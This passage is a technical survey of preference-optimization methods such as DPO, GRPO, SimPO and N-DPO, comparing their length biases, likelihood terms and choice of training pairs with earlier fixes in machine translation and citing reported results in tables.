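Training adjusts θ along with the language model, with either one value shared by all annotators or a separate value for each. The new term takes the same place as R-DPO's penalty, but the data determine its strength. On MultiPref, with length as the attribute, the shared θ settled at about 0.8 for the small model. At a margin of 0, a pair then gets a weight of 0.31β if the longer response won and 0.69β if the shorter one won.

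The table compares the methods on MultiPref. The "gap" is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting human choices when one response is much longer than the other, minus its accuracy when neither is much longer. A positive gap suggests that the model relies on length, and a negative one suggests overcorrection.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
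| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. R-DPO removed more, but it then favored the shorter response in cases where the raters often hadn't. SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, so its success in Lu and colleagues' experiments doesn't generalize to every dataset.

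Voting data alone cannot show how much of the raters' preference for length is bias, however much of it there is. Ferrara and colleagues prove that every predicted vote stays the same if θ falls and the model's own preference for the attribute rises by the same amount. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the raters' shared preference to treat as quality. By default, BA-DPO starts with θ at 0 and the model identical to its reference model, and from that starting point it assigned most of the shared preference to θ in their experiments.

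### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues reported that suppressing one bias can strengthen another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

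Their explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores for several features that only loosely track quality. Once length is penalized, training raises the reward through the others, such as a confident tone. Short answers may also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, which would produce much the same pattern. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the change but doesn't fully separate these explanations.

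Ferrara and colleagues found something similar with R-DPO. At the α that cut answers to 138 tokens, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, up from 62% under ordinary DPO.

Standard tests can miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that if researchers evaluate a correction only on a fixed set of responses, a real improvement, a substitution and an overcorrection can all get identical scores. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every response, because the trained model writes responses that the set doesn't represent. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own output. Translation researchers had the same problem with METEOR, whose heavy weight on recall looked harmless until they used the metric to tune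 a system.

### Why dividing by length is not neutral

GRPO, in its original form, divides each response's contribution by the response's length. If A is the amount by which the reward exceeds the group average, scaled by the spread of rewards in the group, the update is roughly

(A / |y|) · Σ ∇log p(yᵢ)

Suppose two correct answers of 100 and 300 tokens both have an A of 1. Dividing A by length gives each token in the short answer a push of 0.010 and each token in the long one a push of 0.0033, so training reinforces the short answer more strongly per token. If both answers are wrong and have an A of −1, training discourages each token in the long answer less. As *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains, the division encourages brevity in correct answers and length in incorrect ones. The growth in answer length then comes disproportionately from wrong answers, though it can look like a sign that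 the model is learning to reason.

The net effect depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two tendencies roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias does little harm there. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole sequences instead of single tokens. There, correct answers dominate the updates, and responses keep getting shorter.

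Measurements for GRPO are consistent with a small effect on length. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO increased the average length of incorrect answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212. These figures come from only 100 school math problems and a GRPO model early in training, after 100 steps.

The direct way to correct the length bias is to divide every response's loss by the same constant instead of by the response's own length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a corrected version of GRPO while comparing training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones. The performance trends stayed the same, so the length bias had not produced them.

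SimPO also divides by length, so each token in a response of length |y| gets a push proportional to 1/|y|. Tokens in short responses therefore get a stronger push, upward if the response is preferred and downward if it is dispreferred. As in GRPO, the upward and downward effects can offset each other, and the balance depends on the data.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can also favor longer responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens late in a response have higher log-probabilities than early ones, as the model becomes more certain how the text continues. Suppose the first 100 tokens average −1.0 and the next 200 average −0.4. A response that stops after 100 tokens then averages −1.0, while one that runs to 300 averages −0.6.

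With a β of 2.5 and no target lead, SimPO would start with a margin of 1.0 if the long response is preferred and −1.0 if the short one is, giving weights of 0.27β and 0.73β respectively. SimPO would therefore start with something like R-DPO's length penalty, but one that nobody chose or tuned. DPO starts without this penalty because all its margins begin at 0. This difference may help explain why SimPO sometimes produces very short answers, though no experiment above isolates the effect.

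### Comparison with translation

In both fields, the evidence suggests that the average length gap between better and worse training outputs predicts the direction of the first change in output length but not its size, since a small gap can lead to a much larger change. PRO's runaway growth in length on long sentences began when the preferred candidates were about 1% longer than the dispreferred ones, and the next round produced candidates several times too long. With DPO, output length doubled after gaps of 5% and 8%.

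After the first round, the length gap between preferred and dispreferred candidates no longer predicted PRO's behavior, because overlong candidates kept appearing even though they were now dispreferred. In ordinary DPO, the gap never changes, so if the preferred responses are longer at the start, no later batch will contain an overlong answer marked as worse.

Most of translation's fixes for length have a counterpart in preference optimization.

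| Fix in translation | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Ranking outputs by average log-probability | SimPO's length normalization |
| A reward for each word, tuned until output length matches the references | R-DPO's penalty for each token, with the opposite sign and no reference length to tune it on |
| Dropping pairs whose lengths differ too much | Filtering preference pairs by length; SamPO and LD-DPO reduce the influence of surplus tokens instead |
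| Rebalancing or retraining a score that favors long outputs | BA-DPO; removing the length direction from a reward model |
| Comparing total output length with total reference length | None |

PRO's length cap would be easy to try with DPO, but the five-word limit that worked for translation would be far too strict for chatbot responses, which can differ by hundreds of tokens for good reasons. Dropping such pairs would also remove examples where extra detail made an answer better.

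The bigger obstacle is the lack of a reference length. Translation researchers could tune their fixes against the length of the reference translations, but a good chatbot answer may be one sentence or two pages long. Developers can use the starting model's length as a target, as BA-DPO does by default, but that model may already be too wordy or too terse. A judge's score is also a risky substitute. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge model's average scores mostly rose with answer length, from 4.9 before preference training to 6.7 for SamPO.

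## Adding a likelihood term to hold probabilities up

Neural translation researchers usually began sequence-level training with a model already trained on correct translations, and many kept some of that likelihood training going. Preference optimization has adopted both practices. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning, and many developers add a likelihood term, an extra loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. This term is good at keeping the preferred response from becoming much less likely, but it does little to control the probabilities of other responses. It can also make a model worse if the preferred responses are worse than what the model would otherwise write.

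### MIXER's gradual handover

Ranzato and colleagues first trained their German-English model on reference translations for 25 passes through the data. MIXER then applied the likelihood loss to all but the last three tokens of each sentence. The model generated those three itself and learned from the BLEU score of the result. Every five passes, the boundary between the two parts moved three tokens earlier, until the BLEU reward covered the whole sentence. This took about eight stages with their 25-token limit.

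Starting from the end leaves the model only three choices to make after a correct beginning, so most attempts earn some reward. BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7. When training began from a random model, REINFORCE never converged, and mixing the two losses without the gradual handover wasn't enough either.

By the last stage of MIXER's schedule, the likelihood loss is gone, so nothing holds up the reference's probability. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) also reports that MIXER was very sensitive to how training moved from the likelihood loss to the reward, and to settings such as the learning rate.

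### Keeping both losses

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler arrangement. After ordinary likelihood training, Google's system maximized

α · log p(reference | x) + E[r(y)]

with α at 0.017. The reward r is a relative of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1 and takes the smaller of precision and recall.

Even a weight of 0.017 matters, because the log-probability is summed over tokens. For a 30-token reference, raising every token's log-probability by 0.1 adds 0.017 × 3, or 0.051, to the objective. Raising the reward by about five points on a 100-point scale would add the same amount.

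This second stage raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English-French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on English-German. Google also asked people to rate 500 English-French translations, produced by combinations of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before the second stage and 4.44 after it, although BLEU had risen by 0.8. Google then left the stage out of its experiments on production data because it doubted that the higher BLEU reflected better translations. The likelihood term evidently didn't stop training from raising BLEU without improving quality. Google reported no run without the term, so we can't tell how much worse the results would have been.

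*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) varied the weight and found that 0.3 gave the best results on all three of its language pairs. It credits the likelihood loss with making training more stable.

Edunov and colleagues compared two ways of combining the losses. The weighted version is

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_sequence

and worked best with α at 0.3. The constrained version uses one loss or the other for each sentence. If the model's token-level loss on the reference is no higher than that of a frozen baseline model, the sentence gets the sequence-level loss. Otherwise it gets the token-level loss until it has caught up. The table gives BLEU on German-English with MRT as the sequence-level loss and five candidates per sentence.

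| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token-level only | 32.21 |
| MRT only, from the token-level model | 32.45 |
| One of the two losses at random for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Constrained | 32.79 |
| Weighted | 32.85 |

MRT alone gained 0.24 points, and the weighted mixture gained 0.64. These differences are small, but scores in a similar experiment varied by only about 0.1 between runs. On headline writing, the mixture also beat MRT alone on all three measures tested.

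Edunov and colleagues included label smoothing in their token-level loss. Label smoothing penalizes the model for giving any token in the vocabulary too little probability, so it has some influence on tokens that aren't in the reference. MRT gained about twice as much when it started from a model trained with label smoothing as from one trained without it. They think the smoothed model's flatter distributions make a better starting point.

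### The same term in DPO

The best-known preference version comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school math problems and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. Their loss is

L = L_DPO − α · log p(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

with α at 1 and β at 0.1. They repeated the procedure on two other tests, science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition math (MATH). The table shows accuracy after one round.

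| Training | School math (GSM8K) | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On school math, adding the likelihood term raised accuracy by 11 points, and three more rounds with new pairs brought it to 81.6%. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO didn't match this, so starting from a likelihood-trained model doesn't replace keeping the likelihood loss during training. Fine-tuning alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones.

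Pang and colleagues suggest that the likelihood term helps because it stops preferred responses from becoming less likely, as they did under plain DPO on school math. But on the other two tests, the term helped even though plain DPO left the log-probability of preferred responses roughly level or slightly up. On MATH, fine-tuning alone came within a point of the combined loss, so much of the benefit there may come from training on correct solutions.

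The likelihood term is now routine. The TRL training library offers it as a built-in option, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Contrastive preference optimization, a 2024 method for translation, has included one from the start.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes only a fall. If m is the DPO margin, the loss is

L = −log σ( m − β · λ · max(0, log p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x)) )

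The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as it was at the start of training. This is close to Edunov and colleagues' constrained loss, which also applies only when the model does worse than a frozen baseline. Pal and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A leaderboard score can't isolate the penalty's effect, so the controlled comparison below is more informative.

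### Why the preferred response stops falling

Let g₊ and g₋ again be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and let w be 1 − σ(m), the part of DPO's weight that shrinks as the margin grows. With the likelihood term, the update is

(β · w + α / |y⁺|) · g₊ − β · w · g₋

The term raises the ratio between the two pushes, which is always 1 under plain DPO, to

1 + α / (β · w · |y⁺|)

In the earlier example, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the preferred response becomes more likely if this ratio is above 1.2, and the dispreferred one becomes less likely if the ratio is below 3.3. The table uses Pang and colleagues' settings and a 200-token response.

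| Margin | Ratio | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | falls | falls |
| 2 | 1.4 | rises | falls |
| 4 | 3.8 | rises | rises |

Real gradients change during training, so the exact numbers mean little. But the trend should hold generally, because DPO's gradient shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly and the likelihood term's doesn't. The likelihood term is therefore weakest relative to DPO at the start of training, and it can eventually raise the probability of both responses.

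Unlike plain DPO, the combined loss also limits how far the log-probability of the preferred responses can fall. The DPO term starts at 0.69 and can't go below 0, so if training lowers the total loss, the preferred responses' average log-probability per token can drop by at most 0.69/α. This limit is loose when α is 1, since a 200-token response could still lose 139 in log-probability.

DPO-Positive doesn't set a lower limit on the preferred response's probability either, because its penalty is inside σ, where a large enough fall in the dispreferred response's probability can offset it. Suppose λ is 5, β is 0.1, and the log-probabilities have fallen by 5 for the preferred response and 40 for the dispreferred one. The margin is 3.5, the penalty subtracts 2.5, and the loss is 0.31, less than half its starting value.

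### Where the rest of the probability goes

Any one long response has a tiny share of the total probability. Even if the likelihood term makes it a million times more likely, nearly all the probability is still on other responses, and the loss doesn't measure what happens to them.

A small example makes the same point. Suppose there are only four possible outputs, and training includes just the first two.

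| | Start | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output (reward 1) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dispreferred output (reward 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unseen good output (reward 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Unseen bad output (reward 0) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| DPO loss with β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood loss | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| True expected reward | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

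Both losses improve equally in outcomes C and D, and the preferred output becomes more likely in both, even though D leaves the model worse than it was. The likelihood term prevents the preferred output from losing probability, but it doesn't distinguish C from D.

The same gap exists at the level of tokens. At each position in the preferred response, the likelihood term raises the probability of that response's next token and lowers the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion to their current values. It has no direct effect at positions that occur only in other texts, including everything the model writes after it first departs from the preferred response. This is exposure bias again, the problem sequence-level training was meant to solve. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that a junk token still took over the positions after the end of the answer when the term was used.

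### N-DPO

Im and colleagues object that a likelihood term raises the preferred response unconditionally, whereas N-DPO penalizes any drift in the pair's total probability. Write s(y) for exp(log p(y | x) / |y|), the response's typical probability per token, and s_ref(y) for the same quantity under the reference model. The penalty is

λ · ( log [ (s(y⁺) + s(y⁻)) / (s_ref(y⁺) + s_ref(y⁻)) ] )²

If the pair's total probability has fallen, the penalty pushes both responses up, and if it has risen, it pushes both down. The DPO part still separates them, so when the dispreferred response loses probability, the easiest way to keep the total constant is to give that probability to the preferred one. In the four-output example, the total should stay at 0.70, but it is 0.55 in both outcomes. N-DPO would penalize them equally, so it can't distinguish between them either.

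The penalty acts mostly on unlikely tokens, because their log-probabilities have the largest gradients. Im and colleagues see this as an advantage, since unlikely tokens include the outliers that account for much of the fall in probability under DPO.

They compared the methods on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in the average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

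| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

N-DPO had the highest win rate for every model. It's less clear that the penalty is the reason, because N-DPO also normalizes by length. When Im and colleagues removed only the penalty, win rates fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's scores in that test differ from those in the main comparison (29.4% instead of 25.0% for Llama), so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the penalty.

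N-DPO also did not always reduce displacement. It did for Llama, but in the Mistral responses analyzed, the average change in log-probability per token was −0.30 under DPO and −0.48 under N-DPO. For OLMo, the figures were −0.16 and −0.38. N-DPO used a learning rate about three times higher, which probably explains some of the larger drop. The penalty was also weak. If both of Mistral's responses fell by 0.48 per token, the penalty at its λ of 0.1 would be 0.1 × 0.48², or about 0.02, which is very small compared with a DPO loss that starts at 0.69.

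### When the likelihood term does harm

The third row of the table is the strongest evidence against the likelihood term. In that row, adding the term cut Llama's win rate from 18.8% to 4.1%, far below the untrained model. The model trained with it ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% after DPO, so the likelihood loss seems to have outweighed the preference loss.

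This result calls for some caution because Im and colleagues don't list the weight they gave the term, and the size of the damage may well depend on settings. Their figures for the easier AlpacaEval 1 also disagree, with 76% in one table and 94% in another for what appears to be the same method and model. But the term also gave a lower win rate than DPO for the other two models.

A likely cause is the quality of the preferred responses, which only have to be better than one other response. Suppose a model usually writes answers that would score 7 out of 10, and a pair contains answers that score 5 and 3. DPO can learn from the difference between them, for instance that the better one is more specific, but the likelihood term teaches the model to write the answer that scores 5. UltraFeedback's responses come from a mix of models from 2023, many of them weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In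 Pang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the preferred solutions had at least reached the right answer.

Applying the term to correct text does not guarantee a benefit, however. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that solves math problems by writing and running code. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The well-trained version of the model went through three rounds of preference training, and the barely trained version went through one.

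| | Starting model | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three passes of fine-tuning | 77.5%, 46.1% | 83.9%, 51.2% | 81.7%, 49.5% |
| After 100 steps of fine-tuning | 50.8%, 23.7% | 57.8%, 27.9% | 61.0%, 30.1% |

The term helped the model that had barely learned the task, but it made the well-trained model less accurate even though it kept that model's probabilities higher. In the third round, the well-trained model's average log-probabilities were −126 for preferred responses and −222 for dispreferred ones, compared with −166 and −350 without the term, so the dispreferred responses gained much more than the preferred ones. The researchers suspect that the term narrowed the range of solutions the model produced, which left less to learn from in later rounds.

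They also found that plain DPO ruined the model's reasoning within a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but trained well at less than half that rate with preference pairs generated by the current model.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs of similar responses worked better than adding the term.

### Whether the reference model already does this

A likelihood term is not redundant in DPO, even though the reference model is supposed to keep the trained model close to its starting point. The reference model only adds a constant to each pair's log-probability difference, so it can change the size of the step for that pair but not its direction.

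Suppose β is 0.1. If the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 50 and the dispreferred one's by 80, the margin is 3. It is also 3 if the preferred response's has risen by 20 and the dispreferred one's has fallen by 10. DPO gives the pair the same small weight in both cases, and nothing pulls the probabilities back up in the first. The reference model therefore slows training once the two responses are far enough apart, but it doesn't limit how far both probabilities fall.

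Even the full KL penalty from which DPO is derived does little to stop a response's probability from falling. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is an average over the responses that the current model writes, so a response it no longer writes contributes nothing. Suppose a good response has a probability of 10% under the reference model, and training reduces it to zero and spreads the 10% over the other responses in proportion to their probabilities. The divergence is −log 0.9, or 0.105, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.01, whereas a likelihood loss on that response would be infinite.

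Holding the model closer to its starting point can lower its accuracy. In the Gemma experiments, DPO reached 83.9% on GSM8K when the reference model was updated after every round, but only 79.9% when it stayed fixed.

### How far the fix carries over

In machine translation, the likelihood term trained the model on a human translation, which was usually better than anything the model would write. Edunov and colleagues kept this translation separate from the candidates that the sequence-level loss compared. Most preference data has no such reference, and a likelihood term added to DPO trains on the preferred response in the pair, which may be poor even if it is better than the other.

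The likelihood term should therefore carry over best when there is evidence besides the comparison that the preferred responses are good, such as a correct final answer, and when the model can't yet produce such responses reliably. Pang and colleagues' experiments meet both conditions, and the term helped far more there than it ever did in translation. For a capable chat model trained on other models' answers, the evidence favors starting with plain DPO at a low learning rate and adding the term only if the output gets worse.

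A closer copy of the translation recipe would apply the likelihood loss to trusted text from outside the pairs, such as the best of the supervised fine-tuning data. None of the preference experiments above included this. Using trusted text would avoid teaching the model mediocre answers, but would keep the probability of the preferred responses up only to the extent that they resemble that text.

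## Choosing which outputs to train on

A likelihood term helps only if the text it trains on is good enough. Translation researchers also used a second group of fixes, which keep the loss the same but change the outputs it compares. They found that the best target was often a good translation that the system could almost produce already, rather than the best one available. Much of this applies to preference pairs, but pairs of very similar responses cause a problem that translation researchers didn't have to solve.

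### Bold and local updates

Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues compared several targets in *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (2006). Their statistical system translated a sentence, compared its prediction with a target translation, and moved its weights by the difference in feature values:

w ← w + f(target) − f(prediction)

This raises the target's score and lowers the prediction's, much as DPO does with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

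A bold update uses the human reference as the target and skips any sentence whose reference the system can't produce. A local update uses the translation with the best BLEU score from a list of the system's highest-scoring translations. A hybrid makes a bold update where it can and a local one elsewhere. The table gives BLEU on development data.

| System | Bold | Local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
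| Phrases stay in their original order | 34.3 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Neighboring phrases can swap places | 33.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |

Bold updates could use only 1,296 of the 5,000 training sentences in the first system and 1,601 in the second. But this lack of data doesn't explain the result, because the hybrid used as many sentences as local updating and still scored 1.1 points lower in the second system.

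A statistical system assembles a translation from matched phrases, but the reference doesn't show which matches are right. In one example, the system could turn "voté sur demande d'urgence" into the reference, "vote on a request for urgent procedure", by matching the French apostrophe with the English word "a". A bold update rewards that match along with the translation. Bold updates reached a BLEU score of 80 on the training data, compared with 40 for local updates, but the system didn't translate new sentences any better.

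Neural models don't assemble text from matched phrases, so they don't have this exact problem, but reasoning tasks have a similar one. A response can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a judge that checks only the answer will prefer it. *SVSR* (2026) trains models to verify and correct their own reasoning about images. It uses a teacher model to judge the logic and the verification steps as well as the final answer.

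### Hope and fear

Local updates depend on the length of the list. In *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, Chiang (2012) points out that as the list grows, the translation with the highest BLEU becomes as unrealistic a target as the reference. He instead chose both translations to compare by combining the model's score with the loss, which measures how far a translation falls short of the reference in BLEU. The "hope" translation has the highest model score minus loss, and the "fear" translation has the highest model score plus loss. Training moves the weights toward the hope and away from the fear.

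Here is a made-up example with four candidates.

| Candidate | Model score | Loss | Score − loss | Score + loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, but with the wrong verb | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Literal but correct | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Reference, built from mismatched phrases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumble of words | −4 | 9 | −13 | 5 |

The literal translation is the hope, and the fluent error is the fear. A method that chose outputs by BLEU alone would pair the reference with the jumble, which would teach the system nothing about the fluent error it is about to make.

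Multiplying the loss by a weight changes which candidate is the hope. In this example, the hope is the reference at a weight of 5 and the fluent error at 0.2. The fluent error is also the fear, so at 0.2 the system learns nothing. Chiang tried weights from 0.2 to 5 on Arabic-English translation. Larger weights gave faster progress at first, but smaller ones gave better final results, except for 0.2, which might have caught up with more training. He concluded that the candidate with the highest BLEU score is not generally the right target.

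His best system beat minimum error rate training by 2.4 BLEU points, but it also used a different learning algorithm and at least 10,000 extra features. With just 13 features, his methods scored 44.8 to 44.9, slightly below the 45.2 from minimum error rate training. The gain is therefore weak evidence for hope and fear in particular.

### Fresh candidates and stored ones

Edunov and colleagues brought the local update into neural translation. Several of their losses used the model's own best-scoring candidate as the target, mainly because the human reference could destabilize training. In early experiments with one of the hinge losses, the candidate also worked slightly better than the reference.

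They then compared generating new candidates at every training step with generating them once in advance. The starting model scored 32.21 BLEU. Fresh candidates raised this to 32.85 and stored ones to 32.44, but training with stored candidates was 26 times faster. The researchers suggested regenerating candidates occasionally or mixing old and new ones, but left both for later work.

They also compared beam search with random sampling for generating candidates. Beam search gave better validation scores at every set size they tried, although sampling produces more varied candidates. This finding may not carry over to DPO, because translations from one beam are often nearly identical and DPO, unlike MRT, doesn't give such pairs less weight.

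### Fixed and on-policy preference pairs

Most public preference datasets contain responses from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared these responses with ones written by the model being trained, using 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Every starting model tended to assign higher probability to its own responses. Much of the training signal from a fixed dataset therefore comes from text that the model is less likely to write.

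Developers can choose how often to replace the pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the options with a single parameter, s, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online at s = 1, while ordinary DPO never updates the generating model. With an s of 10 or 100, the model still has to generate as many responses, but it can generate many of them in parallel without waiting for the next training step.

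Kim and colleagues give one reason the choice of responses matters. Ignoring how similar responses influence each other, they find that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. At the start of DPO, the model predicts a 50% win rate for every response. A mediocre response therefore becomes more likely if it beats terrible rivals 95% of the time, but less likely if its rivals are good and it wins only 30% of the time. As the model improves, fresh pairs can include better rivals.

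Kim and colleagues also tested better data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several responses from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. They trained on these, generated new preferred responses from the trained model, and trained again. The first improved model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and the second beat the first in 52.1%. The second beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%, but the other two figures would imply 54.8% under the Bradley-Terry model, so the estimates may be off by several points. The second model also had an extra round of training.

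Their theory supports using fresh responses less strongly than it seems to. In a simplified linear model, they prove that repeated rounds of DPO converge on the target. If β and the starting variance are both 1, the error falls to a third of its original size after one round and a twenty-first after ten. But each round also resets the reference model to the current one, and the proof assumes that the data can contain any possible response. Under that assumption, resetting the reference model is enough for convergence, even if the responses always come from the same source.

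*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which the source of the responses does matter. The model has a single parameter, limited to between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles on a value between 0 and 2. Online DPO, in which both responses come from the current model, pushes the value to 4, where the true reward is higher. The example proves that online DPO can do better, but it doesn't prove that it usually does.

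Of the experiments described so far, Pang and colleagues' repeated rounds on school math showed the largest gain from new pairs. Edunov's translation experiment is still the cleanest comparison, because it varied only whether the candidates were newly generated.

### Pushing down what the model would never write

Suppose a dispreferred response contains ten tokens, each of which the model gives a probability of one in 10,000. If training lowers each probability to one in a million, the response's log-probability falls by 46. With β at 0.1 and no change in the preferred response's log-probability, the margin is now 4.6 and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.01, close to its minimum of zero. The model's answers have hardly improved, though, because it almost never wrote those ten tokens before training.

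The update still has side effects. In the simple softmax model, the push on a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nearly at full strength when p is 0.0001 and at half strength when p is 0.5. Repeated pushes like this contribute to the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* argues that pushing an unlikely response down further helps less and less but continues to do harm.

Ren found that the upward push on the preferred response did not cancel this effect in a toy model with 16 tokens, where each token depends only on the one before it. Training on random preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, but adding equally long random dispreferred sequences, with an equal push in the other direction, made them more peaked. Random sequences contain nothing to learn, so the sharpening must have come from the updates themselves.

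On-policy pairs reduce the problem because the dispreferred response, like Chiang's fear candidate, is one the model might write. Ren thinks this is why on-policy DPO often works better.

### Training on both responses first

Ren and Sutherland keep the fixed pairs and change the model. Before DPO, they fine-tune it on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, rather than only the preferred ones as is usual. The dispreferred responses are then less unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability.

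The table shows how often two judge models chose answers from this version over those from a model with the usual fine-tuning. Both had two passes of fine-tuning, followed by the same DPO training.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse responses made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly during DPO, which fits the explanation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges differ by up to 14 points. The new version was also fine-tuned on twice as many responses, which could explain some of the gain. Both versions still produced some degenerate answers.

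The method is a poor choice for safety data, because it would first teach the model to write the harmful responses and then rely on DPO to undo that training. Ren suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable responses instead, which would spread the model's probability more evenly without training on anything harmful.

### Dropping pairs that are too similar

On-policy pairs don't prevent every failure. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the pairs that made models refuse less often were on-policy. As a remedy, they ranked the pairs by length-normalized CHES score and trained on only the 5% with the lowest scores, those whose two responses had the least similar hidden states.

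Razin and colleagues compared this filter with adding a likelihood term to DPO on the full dataset. Both prevented the drop in refusals, but the filter raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell when they kept more than that.

High-scoring pairs tended to contain either two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. The drop is surprising for the pairs of harmful answers, because lowering the probability of both answers might have been expected to favor refusals. Similarity seems to predict that the preferred response will lose probability, but it predicts poorly which outputs will gain it.

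The filter needs only one pass of the model over the data, with no training. Its bigger drawback is that it discards at least 85% of the pairs. For a task like refusal, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping the pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. CHES is more useful when there is no simple rule like this.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* objects that similar pairs still contain useful information. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update direction. Because the test checks each response separately, a change that lowers both probabilities doesn't pass. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods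 on several model families. However, ComPO selects pairs whose responses have similar probabilities under the reference model, and these need not have similar hidden states. For example, "Yes" and "No" can be equally likely answers to a question. ComPO's results therefore don't show that the pairs Razin and colleagues dropped were worth keeping.

### Is there a best distance between responses?

Translation's filters removed pairs that differed too much in length or score, while the CHES filter removes pairs that are too similar. These filters are compatible because they measure different things. PRO's trouble came from pairing decent translations with jumbled text of much lower quality. CHES compares hidden states and does not measure quality.

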